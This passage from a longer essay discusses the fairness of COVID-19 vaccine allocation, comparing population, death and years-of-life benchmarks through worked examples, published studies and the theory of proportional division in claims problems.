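| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.4% | 2.00 | 0.57 |

American Indians and Alaska Natives, in the last row, are an exception to the pattern. They look hard hit on the weighted figures but lightly hit on the census figures, probably because many lived far from the first outbreaks. Weighting therefore doesn't always hide a minority's burden. But Cowger and colleagues warn that this group's numbers are unreliable, and the National Center for Health Statistics estimates that death certificates under-report the group's deaths by 33%.

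The Hispanic row has a different problem, because none of these figures is adjusted for age and Hispanic Americans are relatively young. Their ratio of 0.91 therefore does not establish that they were doing slightly better than average. Partly for this reason, Cowger and colleagues asked the CDC to publish death rates broken down by age. They also wanted the agency to stop adjusting for place.

That combination is defensible if the aim is to measure injustice. Segregation is a wrong done to people, while their age mostly isn't. A group's age structure can also reflect past injustice, as it does when its members die young, but adjusting for age usually reveals the extra danger such a group faces, while adjusting for place tends to conceal it.

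The CDC had dropped the weighted figures from its charts by December 2021, though it kept them in a table and in the data file. It explained that the virus had spread more widely, so there was less need to match the population to the places with outbreaks, but it did not concede the argument about segregation. The weighted and unweighted populations converge as an epidemic evens out, and would be identical if every county's share of deaths equalled its share of the population.

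For allocating vaccine, the weighted population has a use that neither side mentioned. Suppose the government sent doses to counties in proportion to their deaths, and each county gave them out at random. Each group would then get its weighted population share, provided the weights follow each county's share of deaths, as Cowger and colleagues describe them. (The National Center for Health Statistics describes multiplying each county's population by its deaths, which would give large counties more weight than that.)

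In May 2020, Black people made up 12.5% of the census population, 18.2% of the weighted population and 22.4% of deaths. Sending doses to the hardest-hit counties would therefore have closed 5.7 points of the 9.9-point gap between their population share and their death share. To close the other 4.2 points, the government would have had to favour some people over others within the same county.

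## Judging an allocation by the deaths it prevents

Population, deaths and age-adjusted deaths are all benchmarks for judging how many doses each group gets. Some critics think counting doses is a mistake, because a dose helps someone at high risk far more than someone at low risk. They would instead compare the deaths prevented, or the years of life saved, in each group.

In Project Syndicate's *The Ethics of Prioritizing COVID-19 Vaccination*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that saving lives should come first, and that vaccinating racial groups in proportion to their share of the community "is not ethically significant". He was responding to a proposal from Kathleen Dooling, a CDC official, to vaccinate about 87 million essential workers before the 53 million Americans aged 65 and over. Because older Americans are disproportionately white, the proposal would have sent more doses to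 minorities, but it would also have led to between 0.5% and 6.5% more deaths.

Singer replies that minorities are only slightly under-represented among people over 65, who make up a hugely disproportionate share of the dead. Putting workers first would therefore have led to more deaths in minority communities too. The CDC's advisers eventually narrowed the group to about 30 million front-line workers and gave people over 75 the same priority.

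Singer thinks people at equal risk should get equal treatment, which might make a Black man of 72 eligible while a white man of 74 waits. He would use race only as evidence of risk, as doctors do when they screen Black men for prostate cancer at a younger age.

### Four ways to divide the doses

Suppose each group in the invented country hands out its doses at random. Without vaccine, 1,600 out of every million people in A would die. The vaccine is 90% effective, so a million doses in A prevent 1,440 deaths. In B, where the death rate is half as high, they prevent 720. If A gets *a* million of the 30 million doses, the number of deaths prevented is

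$$1440a + 720(30 - a) = 21600 + 720a$$

Each million doses moved from B to A prevents another 720 deaths, until everyone in A has had a dose. To save the most lives, the government should give A 25 million doses and B the other 5 million.

It could instead try to leave everyone with the same risk. The number of deaths that still occur, divided by the number of people in millions, must then be the same in both groups:

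$$\frac{40000 - 1440a}{25} = \frac{60000 - 720(30 - a)}{75}$$

Multiplying both sides by 75 gives 120,000 − 4,320*a* = 38,400 + 720*a*, so *a* is about 16.2. These are the results beside the two proportional splits:

| Principle | A's share of doses | Deaths prevented | Remaining deaths per 100,000, A | Remaining deaths per 100,000, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 25% | 27,000 | 117 | 58 |
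| Death share | 40% | 30,240 | 91 | 63 |
| Equal remaining risk | 54% | 33,260 | 67 | 67 |
| Most lives saved | 83% | 39,600 | 16 | 75 |

Dividing doses in proportion to deaths gives people in A twice as many doses per head because they face twice the risk. This neither saves the most lives nor equalises risk. One could defend it as a lottery in which a person's chance of a dose rises with their risk, but that is a separate principle. Someone who supports the death share because it saves lives or reduces inequality should want A to get more than 40%.

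Saving the most lives also has an odd result, in that A starts out in twice as much danger as B but ends up in about a fifth as much.

The death benchmark also gives a different verdict if we apply it to deaths prevented. Under the population split, 10,800 of the 27,000 deaths prevented are in A. That is 40%, the same as A's share of expected deaths, so its fair-share ratio is 1.00. Under the death-share split, A has 57% of the deaths prevented, a ratio of 1.43. So someone who wants the vaccine's benefit to be proportional to deaths should divide the doses by population, at least when groups hand them out at random.

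### Vaccinating the oldest first

Suppose the government ignores the groups and gives all 30 million doses to people over 65, which is exactly enough for all of them. This prevents 90% of their 70,000 expected deaths, or 63,000, far more than any division of randomly assigned doses can prevent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 5 million | 25 million |
| Share of doses | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Deaths prevented | 18,000 | 45,000 |
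| Deaths remaining | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Remaining deaths per 100,000 | 88 | 20 |

By every dose benchmark, A does worse under this allocation than under any of the four splits above. A's ratio is 0.67 by population and 0.42 by deaths. But with fewer than half as many doses in A, this allocation prevents more deaths there than the death-share split does (18,000 against 17,280), because every dose in A goes to someone in great danger.

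A's complaint is about the deaths that remain. It has a quarter of the people but suffers 22,000 of the 37,000 deaths, and its death rate is now 4.4 times B's instead of twice. Compared with the population split at random, both groups are safer, but the relative inequality between them is larger.

A's 16.7% of the doses equals its share of the people over 65. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* recommends dividing doses between territories this way. An allocator first ranks classes of people by priority across the whole country, then divides each class's doses in proportion to how many of its members live in each territory. The article proves that this is the only rule that serves higher-priority classes first everywhere and gives members of the same class the same chance of a dose wherever they live.

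The proof takes the classes as given, but the choice of classes greatly affects how many deaths are prevented. With only 10 million doses and a single class for everyone over 65, A would get 1.7 million doses and the country would prevent 21,000 deaths. But people over 65 in A are twice as likely to die as those in B. Giving them their own class, ahead of people over 65 in B, would prevent 27,000.

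### Front-line workers or people aged 65 to 74

American states faced a similar choice in early 2021, after giving priority to health workers, nursing homes and people over 75. *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* (Rumpler, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) compares giving the next doses to everyone aged 65 to 74 outside long-term care with giving them to front-line workers outside health care, such as teachers, drivers and shop staff.

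They took COVID-19 deaths up to the end of January 2021 by age, race and state, excluded deaths in nursing homes, and assumed that later deaths would follow the same pattern. Their death counts did not show who was a front-line worker, so they assumed these workers died at 1.56 times the average rate for their age, race and state. They also assumed that every group accepted the vaccine at the same rate and that it was 95% effective.

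| Group | Share of doses, older people first | Share of doses, workers first | Deaths prevented per million vaccinated, older people first | Deaths prevented per million vaccinated, workers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.6% | 58.2% | 192 | 21 |
| Hispanic | 9.0% | 19.7% | 82 | 24 |
| Black | 10.0% | 13.2% | 78 | 15 |
| Asian | 4.7% | 5.4% | 15 | 3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 375 | 66 |

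Compared with putting older people first, putting workers first would more than double the Hispanic share of doses but prevent fewer than a third as many Hispanic deaths. Putting older people first would also save more lives in the three smaller groups the study covers. The allocation that looks fairer by race is therefore worse for every racial group, which is a strong argument against judging fairness by doses alone.

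Comparing shares of the deaths prevented would be misleading here too. Hispanic people account for 36% of the deaths prevented when workers go first and 22% when older people do, so putting older people first appears to hurt them, even though it saves far more of them. A fair-share ratio only compares one group with the others, so we need the actual numbers of deaths to see whether everyone is worse off.

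Vaccinating older people rather than workers has a smaller advantage when measured in years of life saved instead of deaths prevented, since workers are younger. It saves 3.1 times as many years overall, but only 1.9 times as many among Hispanic people. Among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders it appears to save fewer years, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

The result also depends on how much risk workers are assumed to face. Rumpler and colleagues found that vaccinating older people first saved more lives in every group when workers' risk was at most 2.4 times the average. At three or four times the average, vaccinating workers first saved more years of life in four of the seven groups. They say such a large difference is most likely during a lockdown, when everyone else stays at home.

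They also left out the protection that vaccinated workers give to other people. In a model that includes transmission, described in UC Davis' *Prioritizing Who Gets Vaccinated for COVID-19 Saves Lives*, using both age and essential work to set priorities did substantially better than using age alone. That is a reason to vaccinate workers along with older people or soon after them. It doesn't establish that workers should usually go first, since indirect protection would have to make up for a gap of nearly six to one in direct protection.

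### Adding race or place to age

Age predicts the risk of death well, but not perfectly. Rumpler and colleagues note that in 2020 Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 died of COVID-19 at a higher rate than white Americans aged 55 to 64. A strict age rule would still vaccinate the white group first because it is older.

Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021), in *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, tested whether combining age with race or place would improve an allocation rule. They used death certificates from 2020, covering 24,880 deaths in California and 2,584 in Minnesota. They left out long-term care residents and, in California, health workers, because both groups already had priority.

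For each rule, the researchers calculated the 2020 death rate among the people it would make eligible. If doses are scarce and go to eligible people at random, a higher rate means each dose prevents more deaths. This assumes the groups' relative risks stay the same in 2021. The main results held when the researchers used only deaths from November and December.

They began with a rule that vaccinates everyone over 75 and nobody else. These are the percentages of each group's deaths that it would cover:

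| Group | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% |
| Asian | 61% | 32% |
| Black | 40% | 33% |
| Latino | 35% | 27% |

Once eligibility moves down to 65, the age rule no longer puts the people in greatest danger first. In California, Latinos over 55 had a higher death rate than the average for people aged 65 to 69, and in Minnesota the same was true of people of colour over 50. States therefore made some people wait up to three months longer than others who were in less danger.

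Adding these younger high-risk groups to the age rule directed doses to people in greater danger in both states. This is close to Singer's principle of equal treatment at equal risk. But Wrigley-Field and colleagues doubted that American courts or voters would accept priority by race, so they used neighbourhoods instead. They sorted neighbourhoods by deprivation and by whether they were in a major metropolitan area, and made an age group eligible there if its death rate exceeded that of the youngest group eligible statewide.

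In California this worked about as well as adding people of colour as a whole, but less well than adding Latinos alone. In Minnesota it worked less well than using race. The improvement over age alone was only 3% to 9%, because the rule added few people.

The gain was much larger in comparison with another policy. Several states lowered the age limit for everyone, sometimes because minorities were dying younger. Wrigley-Field and colleagues compared that with lowering it only in high-risk neighbourhoods:

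| Who becomes eligible | Deaths per 100,000 eligible people, California | Deaths per 100,000 eligible people, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 60 to 74 | 145 | 95 |
| Everyone aged 70 to 74, and people aged 60 to 69 in high-risk neighbourhoods | 222 | 179 |

In California, people of colour made up about the same fraction of those eligible under both rules, so counting eligible people by race would have shown little difference between the rules. But each dose would prevent about 50% more deaths under the second, narrower rule. That advantage lasts only while doses are scarce. With enough vaccine for everyone aged 60 to 74, the broader rule would prevent more deaths in total, because it includes everyone the narrower one does.

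Some states went further and offered vaccine to all adults in the hardest-hit areas. When the researchers added every adult in California's 500 worst-affected census tracts to a rule for people aged 65 to 69, the death rate among those vaccinated fell from 158 to 145 per 100,000, because most of the people added were young. If the local campaign also made older residents 50% more likely to get vaccinated, the rate rose to 185. So a neighbourhood campaign needs to reach older residents who would otherwise go unvaccinated, for example through home visits or walk-in clinics.

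### The Fair Priority Model

The Fair Priority Model, which Emanuel and colleagues proposed in place of COVAX's split by population, has three phases:

| Phase | Aim | Countries that come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent premature deaths | Those where a dose saves the most years of life |
| 2 | Also reduce poverty and economic loss | Those where a dose saves the most years of life, reduces poverty most and prevents the largest loss of national income |
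| 3 | End the spread of the virus | Those with the highest transmission rates |

The world would move to phase 2 when, for instance, COVID-19 was causing the loss of no more years of life than influenza does. Phase 3 might start when poverty had returned to its pre-pandemic level. A government could keep vaccine for its own citizens until each infected person was infecting fewer than one other on average. After that, it should release doses to countries still struggling to control the virus.

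The measure in phase 1 is standard expected years of life lost. Each death, in whatever country, counts for the years a person of that age could expect to live under the lowest death rates observed anywhere in the world. If we consider only the people vaccinated, the years saved by the next dose in country *i* are

$$s_i = e\sum_a p_{ia}\, m_{ia}\, L_a$$

where $e$ is the vaccine's effectiveness, $p_{ia}$ is the chance that the dose goes to someone of age *a*, $m_{ia}$ is that person's risk of dying without it, and $L_a$ is the years they would lose. The full measure also includes deaths the pandemic causes indirectly, such as those of patients whom an overcrowded hospital can't treat.

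An allocator sends each dose to the country where $s_i$ is highest at that point. This is not a proportional rule, and a country's past deaths matter only if they help predict future ones. Emanuel and colleagues explicitly reject backward-looking allocation, whether to reward or punish a government's response or to redress past injustice. A country that has had many deaths might get little vaccine if most of its people are now immune or its health system can't deliver the doses.

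Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can change the allocation completely. Here, A and B are two countries that vaccinate their oldest people first. As before, we assume that a death under 65 means 45 lost years of life and a death over 65 means 12.

| Who gets the dose | Deaths prevented per 100,000 doses | Years of life saved per 100,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| A, over 65 | 360 | 4,320 |
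| A, under 65 | 90 | 4,050 |
| B, over 65 | 180 | 2,160 |
| B, under 65 | 18 | 810 |

To prevent the most deaths, the allocator vaccinates everyone over 65, and A gets 16.7% of the doses. To save the most years of life, it vaccinates everyone in A before anyone in B, and A gets 83.3%. The second plan saves 1.13 million years instead of 756,000, but prevents 45,000 deaths instead of 63,000. Neither plan gives A close to 52% of the doses, which is its share of the years lost, so dividing doses in proportion to years lost would not save the most years.

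In *Combatting Covid-19*, the bioethicist Harris (2020) objects to counting years of life at all. Harris writes that "life years are not lives" and that everyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing by dying, the rest of their life. On this view, every unwanted death is premature, and equal concern means counting each person once. Harris would give early vaccination to the people most vulnerable to the disease, including everyone over 65.

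Harris is wrong to treat the model as mainly a rule for choosing between individuals, since it leaves each country to divide its own doses. But the objection also applies between countries. In the example, counting years moves 20 million doses from older people in B to younger people in A, which saves 18,000 people in A but leads to 36,000 more deaths in B. Emanuel and colleagues would defend this by saying that an early death is a greater loss, and that people who die young are often disadvantaged in other ways. That seems a good reason to give the young some extra weight, but it is much less clear whether it justifies letting two people die to save one.

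The same measure has since appeared in a dispute about scarce drugs for diabetes and obesity. *Fair Allocation of GLP-1 and Dual GLP-1-GIP Receptor Agonists. Reply* (2024) argues that years of life lost can address racial disparities without allocating the drugs by race. This works where a disadvantaged group dies young, as A does.

### Relying on forecasts

A census can tell an allocator how many people live in a country, but the number of deaths a dose will prevent depends on events that haven't happened yet. Hogan and colleagues recalculated the best global division of 2 billion doses under different assumptions:

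| Assumption | High-income countries' share of doses | Low-income countries' share of doses |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 33.2% | 6.2% |
| Vaccine prevents illness but not infection | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Tighter restrictions continue after vaccination | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Main assumptions, counting years of life instead of deaths | 33.2% | 25.6% |
| *Share of world population* | *15.9%* | *8.7%* |

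High-income countries should get about twice their population share under the main assumptions, and slightly less than their population share if restrictions stay tight. Nobody knew in advance which would happen. Counting years of life involves a moral choice as well as a forecast, and it changes the low-income share more than any of the forecasts shown here.

Forecasts can also change who should be vaccinated first within a country. Hogan and colleagues found that, in all but the poorest countries, it could be better to vaccinate younger people, who spread the virus most, once there was enough vaccine for somewhere between 20% and 40% of the population, provided the vaccine blocked infection. The invented country has enough for 30%, so the advice to vaccinate everyone over 65 might not hold in a model that includes transmission. In a model described by the University of Colorado Boulder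 (2021), putting younger adults first was better only where the virus was already under control and the vaccine blocked transmission well. The United States was not in that situation that January.

Emanuel and colleagues reply that a simple measure such as population avoids approximation only because it doesn't measure what matters. They also doubt that governments would exaggerate their epidemics to get more vaccine, because governments need to reassure investors and visitors. That is plausible for published case counts, but a government could submit a pessimistic forecast to a vaccine pool without alarming many visitors.

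A better reply is that an allocator often doesn't need the exact optimum. *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* compared the CDC's order of priority with many alternatives in a model. No single order was best for all of deaths, years of life, cases and infections, but the best alternative for deaths would have reduced them by only 0.19%. This suggests that small errors in the order of priority matter little, but it is less reassuring when the forecast of the epidemic itself is wrong. In that case, as we saw, dividing supply between countries by population may be safer.

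### Small groups and low-risk groups

A rule that saves the most lives can leave a group with no doses. Suppose the invented country also has a small group C, with a million people and 60 expected deaths per 100,000. If each group hands out its doses at random, the rule gives doses to everyone in A first and the rest to B, where the risk is 80 per 100,000, so C gets none.

What happens to C hardly affects the total. Taking 300,000 doses from B to cover 30% of C would prevent 162 deaths in C and allow 216 in B, a net loss of 54 lives out of 39,600. Someone who thinks every group should get something could therefore guarantee C a minimum with few additional deaths.

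Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*, would question whether C has a claim. They argue that fairness concerns the claims of persons, not countries, and that equal shares for countries are probably incompatible with giving individuals equal weight while doing the most for health. On this view, a person in C waits because their risk is low, and would wait just as long if they belonged to a large group.

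That reply works only if the allocator looks at individual risk. Suppose two-thirds of C's deaths are among its 100,000 people over 65, whose risk is 400 per 100,000. They are in as much danger as the over-65s in A, but an allocator who compares only group averages would miss them because C's average is low. Ranking people by age and group together would put them at the front of the queue, which removes most of the neglect without giving C any special status.

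Real data may not be good enough to show at what age a small group's risk justifies priority. Wrigley-Field and colleagues did not analyse Native Americans separately because there were too few of them in the two states, so an allocator using the same figures could not have determined that age for Native Americans.

### The inequality that remains

Preventing as many deaths as possible can leave one group with most of the deaths that still happen. UCSF's *Place-Based Vaccine Distribution*, a university briefing from March 2021, estimated that people aged 65 and over accounted for 73% of California's earlier deaths, excluding health workers and nursing-home residents. The share was 88% among white people, 70% among Black people and 62% among Latinos. Latinos accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths among people under 65, whom an age-based rule would not have vaccinated first.

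One reply is that A's under-65s come next, because they are the unvaccinated people in the greatest danger in the invented country after the first 30 million doses. Another 20 million doses would cover all of them and cut A's remaining deaths from 22,000 to 4,000, or 16 per 100,000, which is slightly below B's rate of 20. The inequality is therefore temporary if more vaccine arrives soon, although that doesn't help anyone who dies in the meantime.

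If no more vaccine is coming, the government could equalise the risk by moving 11.3 million doses from older people in B to younger people in A. Both groups would then average 47 deaths per 100,000. This would prevent 10,200 deaths in A but cause 20,400 in B. Singer's principle rules that out, but someone who thinks A's extra danger results from injustice might accept a smaller transfer, even though it would still cause two deaths in B for each one it prevented in A.

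## What the mathematics of proportional division settles

A rule that prevents as many deaths as possible is not a proportional rule, so anyone who defends a proportional split needs a different argument. The oldest is Aristotle's principle of equal ratios. He notes that a proportional division leaves two people's relative position unchanged. If worth means wealth, someone twice as rich as their neighbour gets twice as much and is still twice as rich afterwards.

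### Claims and their strength

The philosopher John Broome gave the idea a modern form in "Fairness" (1990), arguing that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to the person who would receive the good. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, points out that benefiting from something isn't enough to create a claim to it. Someone who needs an onion to cook dinner would benefit from having one, but hardly anybody owes them one.

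Broome's principle can support either population or deaths as the benchmark. Suppose everyone has a claim to a dose, and the strength of the claim is the person's risk of dying. If each person's chance of a dose is proportional to that risk, a group's share of doses equals its share of expected deaths, because its expected deaths are the sum of its members' risks. If everyone's claim is equally strong, the same reasoning gives each group its population share.

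Applying the principle therefore requires an ethical judgement before any numbers can be calculated. Piller illustrates this with a young patient and an old one who need the same scarce treatment. The young patient's claim is stronger if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical treatment.

Broome also holds that weaker claims must count for something. When a good can't be divided, he suggests a lottery in which people with stronger claims get a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, the lottery would sometimes let the first person die to save the second person's finger. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery in such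 a case, because giving the medicine to the first person neglects only a very weak claim. The lottery is more plausible when the claims are nearly equal.

Fairness in Broome's sense is also purely comparative. If someone owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another and has 40 left, paying them 5 and 15 is as fair as paying them 10 and 30. Broome thinks the debtor should pay out all the money, but for reasons other than fairness. The fair-share ratio has the same limitation, since a government could destroy half its vaccine without changing any group's ratio.

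Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, argue that leaving claims unsatisfied is itself unfair. They distinguish a claim's strength from its amount, which is the most the claimant is entitled to. The debtor's two creditors have equally strong claims with different amounts. In the vaccine case, each person's claim is for one dose, but some claims may be stronger than others.

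In their follow-up, *How to be absolutely fair Part II* (2024), Wintein and Heilmann consider a debtor who has 80 and owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another, where the first creditor's claim is twice as strong as the second's. Strict proportion would pay the first creditor in full and the second only half, leaving 30 unspent. Wintein and Heilmann would pay both in full. Their rule gives the full amount to anyone whose proportional share would exceed it, then divides the rest in proportion to strength.

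The invented country needs this rule if the strength of a claim is the risk of dying, because strict proportion would give people over 65 in A a 120% chance of a dose. With their chance capped at 100%, the 30 million doses go as follows:

| Group | Risk per 1,000 people | Chance of a dose | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over 65 | 4.0 | 100% | 5.0 million |
| B, over 65 | 2.0 | 63% | 15.6 million |
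| A, under 65 | 1.0 | 31% | 6.3 million |
| B, under 65 | 0.2 | 6% | 3.1 million |

A gets 37.5% of the doses, slightly less than its share of deaths because of the cap. This plan prevents about 52,300 deaths, compared with 63,000 if all the doses go to people over 65. Giving weaker claims some weight therefore leads to about 10,700 more deaths, which seems too many to accept for the sake of proportion. Hooker's objection is stronger here than in the medicine case, because millions of people have the weaker claims.

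### Claims problems

Economists usually take the claims as given and study how to divide the good. The formal study of these problems began in earnest with Barry O'Neill in 1982, according to *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014). Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler added an influential analysis in 1985. A claims problem consists of an amount $E$ and claims $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ that add up to at least $E$. A rule must divide all of $E$ without giving anyone a negative amount or more than they claim.

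Three of the standard rules are:

- Proportional: claimant $i$ gets $\lambda c_i$.
- Constrained equal awards: claimant $i$ gets $\min(c_i, \lambda)$, so everyone gets the same amount unless they claimed less.
- Constrained equal losses: claimant $i$ gets $\max(c_i - \lambda, 0)$, so everyone falls short by the same amount unless that would leave them with less than nothing.

In each case, we choose $\lambda$ to make the awards add up to $E$. For claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6, the results are:

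| Rule | Claim of 1 | Claim of 3 | Claim of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.86 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Constrained equal awards | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

All three rules treat equal claims equally, and none gives a larger claim less than a smaller one, so basic impartiality does not single out the proportional rule. *Historical claims problems* (2025) lists all three among the classical rules, along with a hybrid of the last two called the Talmud rule. Wintein and Heilmann note that economists, unlike philosophers who follow Broome, give the proportional rule no special moral status. Economists also use "claim" loosely, sometimes just for what people want or demand.

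In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005), the example of claims of 1, 3 and 3 illustrates an advantage of the proportional rule. If the second claimant transfers 1 of their claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3. Constrained equal awards then gives everyone 2, so the first two claimants together get 4 instead of 3.5 and can split the gain at the third claimant's expense. The proportional rule gives them 3.43 between them with or without the transfer.

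Groups can gain in a similar way without anyone cheating. If each person in the invented country claims one dose, A claims 25 million and B claims 75 million. The constrained equal awards rule gives each group 15 million. But if we count B as two groups of 37.5 million, each of the three groups gets 10 million, and B's total rises to 20 million. The proportional rule gives B 22.5 million in both cases. Equal awards can make sense for creditors, but a group is only a collection of claimants, and someone has to decide where to draw its boundaries.

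The proportional rule also gives the same result whether a division takes one stage or several. Moreno-Ternero (2009), in *The Proportional Rule for Multi-Issue Bankruptcy Problems*, imagines a central government that can't afford everything its regions request for health, education and roads. It could divide the money among all the requests at once, or first among the purposes and then among the regions. He proves that, among rules that ignore claimants' names and are unaffected by claims of zero, only the proportional rule always gives the same result both ways.

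In Moreno-Ternero's numerical example, one region requests 1 for the first purpose and 5 for the second, another requests 4 and 2, and the government has 5. The proportional rule gives each region 2.5 whether the money is divided in one stage or two. Constrained equal awards gives the first region 2.33 in one stage and 2.25 in two. He can add up a region's requests because they are all in money. People and deaths have no common unit, so combining them requires more than addition.

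### The theorem for several benchmarks

Ju and colleagues allow each party to have several characteristics, such as a number of people and a number of deaths. Let $c_{ik}$ be the amount of characteristic $k$ that party $i$ has, and let $\bar c_k$ be the total across all parties. They consider rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule hands out everything.
- A party with none of the characteristics gets nothing.
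- Nobody gets a negative amount.
- If some parties reallocate their characteristics among themselves, their combined award stays the same.

Nobody can literally hand over people or deaths, but redrawing the boundary between two districts has much the same effect.

With three or more parties, any rule that meets these conditions for every possible distribution of the characteristics must have the form

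$$x_i = E \sum_k W_k \frac{c_{ik}}{\bar c_k}$$

where $x_i$ is the amount party *i* gets. The weights $W_k$ are never negative and add up to 1. They can depend on the totals and on $E$, but not on how the characteristics are distributed among the parties. Since $c_{ik}/\bar c_k$ is the party's share of benchmark *k*, the party's share of the good is a weighted average of its benchmark shares.

The proof starts by holding the totals and $E$ fixed. If the parties other than *i* reallocate their characteristics among themselves, their combined award stays the same. Because the rule distributes all of $E$, party *i*'s award stays the same too. Each party's award therefore depends only on its own characteristics.

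The award also doesn't depend on which party has the characteristics. Suppose party *i* has characteristics $x$ and party *j* has none, so *j* gets nothing. If *i* transfers all of $x$ to *j*, their combined award can't change, but now *i* gets nothing, so *j* must get what *i* got before. We can therefore call this award $w(x)$ for either party.

Now suppose *i* has $x$ and *j* has $y$. Together they get $w(x) + w(y)$. If *j* passes everything to *i*, then *i* gets $w(x+y)$ and *j* gets nothing, so

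$$w(x+y) = w(x) + w(y)$$

A third party has to hold whatever characteristics are left over, which is why the theorem needs at least three.

An additive function that is never negative must be linear, so every unit of a characteristic adds the same amount to a party's share. A party that had all of characteristic *k* and nothing else would get some fraction $W_k$ of the good. A party with a tenth of that characteristic gets a tenth of $W_k$ for it, and adding up over the characteristics gives the formula. The weights sum to 1 because the rule distributes all of the good.

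With only two parties, the fourth condition rules nothing out, because their combined award is always the whole supply. To test a rule for dividing doses between A and B, we have to split one of them into districts. Ju and colleagues also prove a version that lets parties merge or split, and it gives the same formula even for two parties.

Without the second condition, a rule could give each party a fixed amount unrelated to its characteristics, such as a minimum for every state, and divide the rest according to a weighted average. Such a rule can prevent existing parties from gaining by reallocating characteristics among themselves, but a party can still gain by splitting. If every party gets a minimum of 2 million doses, B can get a second minimum by becoming two parties.

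### How much the weights leave open

If people and deaths are the only characteristics, A's share must be between 25% and 40%. With other characteristics, the range is much wider. These rules all fit the formula:

| Characteristics | Weights | A's share of doses |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65; people under 65 | 100%; 0% | 17% |
| All people; all deaths | 53%; 47% | 32% |
| Deaths under 65; deaths over 65 | 30%; 70% | 40% |
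| Years of life lost; years lived with disability | 81%; 19% | 47% |
| Deaths under 65; deaths over 65 | 70%; 30% | 55% |

The second row is the compromise an official could choose to justify giving A 32%. The third is the ordinary death share, since 30% of all deaths occur before age 65, and the fourth is the share of disability-adjusted life years. The last is the average of the death shares in the two age bands, weighted by the standard population.

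The weights in the first row come from a priority order. Ju and colleagues discuss bankruptcy law, under which a firm's bondholders get their money before its stockholders. They prove that the weight on each type of claim must then equal the fraction of the estate that goes to that type when the estate is divided in order of priority. If older people come first, the over-65s have all the weight with 30 million doses. With 50 million, they have 60% and the under-65s have 40%, so A's share is 21%. The rule described earlier for vaccinating the oldest first, which serves each priority class everywhere before moving to the next, belongs to the same family.

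Bergantiños, Chamorro and colleagues set the weights differently. Their rule divides the estate among the issues by constrained equal awards, then divides each issue's amount in proportion to the parties' claims. They apply it to natural resources shared between countries and to education and research budgets shared between universities. The rule also fits the formula, because its first stage uses only the total claimed for each issue.

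The theorem excludes some rules but does not determine whether deaths should have a weight of 10% or 90%. That judgement has to come from the purpose of the allocation or the claims people have.

### When the boundaries change the answer

Some plausible ways of combining benchmarks do not fit the formula. One is to give each group the larger of its two shares, and then scale all the shares down until they add up to 100%. Suppose B consists of two districts, B1 and B2:

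| | Population share | Death share | Larger share | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 40% | 40% | 33.3% |
| B1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33.3% |
| B2 | 35% | 40% | 40% | 33.3% |

B gets 66.7% in total. If we redraw the boundary so that B's two districts are identical, each has 37.5% of the people and 30% of the deaths. The larger shares are now 40%, 37.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 115%, so B's total falls to 75 ÷ 115 = 65.2%. B loses about 435,000 of the 30 million doses, although its population and deaths have not changed.

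Age-adjusted deaths fail the test as well. Suppose A consists of two districts with different death rates, and the standard population is 70% under 65 and 30% over 65:

| District | People under 65 | Deaths under 65 | People over 65 | Deaths over 65 | Adjusted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 million | 15,000 | 1 million | 8,000 | 37,950 |
| A2 | 10 million | 5,000 | 4 million | 12,000 | 17,500 |
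| A as a whole | 20 million | 20,000 | 5 million | 20,000 | 47,500 |

The districts' adjusted deaths add up to 55,450, not 47,500. B still has 55,500, so A's share rises from 46% to 50%, a gain of about 1.2 million doses. If A1 and A2 had been identical, A's share would have stayed at 46%.

The increase comes mainly from older people in A1, who die at a rate of 8 per 1,000. The adjustment treats 30% of A1's 11 million people as if they were over 65, so it applies that high rate to 3.3 million people instead of 1 million. Calculating age-adjusted shares for Black and Indigenous Americans separately and adding them up may therefore give a different figure from combining the groups first.

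Averaging each group's shares of the deaths in the two age bands passes the test, even though it is not a proper adjustment for age. It applies fixed weights to real deaths, which add up to the same total however we draw the boundaries. This makes averaging a more stable basis for dividing doses, though not a better measure of relative risk.

Wintein and Heilmann discuss a related condition, that people can't gain by combining or splitting their claims, and doubt that such resistance to manipulation has anything to do with fairness. Their doubt seems right for creditors, because a rule that can be manipulated could still be fair among honest people. It is less convincing for groups, since it's hard to see why a person's prospects should depend on how an official divides up someone else's district.

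But the condition also favors some theories of fairness over others. Under the rule that saves the most lives when each group hands out its doses at random, B gets 5 million doses after everyone in A has had one. This assumes that B's two districts are identical, each with a death rate of 80 per 100,000. If one district instead has 10 million people and 30,000 deaths, a rate of 300 per 100,000, the rule vaccinates that district first, and B's total rises to 10 million doses. That violates the fourth condition, but it is what we should want if the aim is to save lives.

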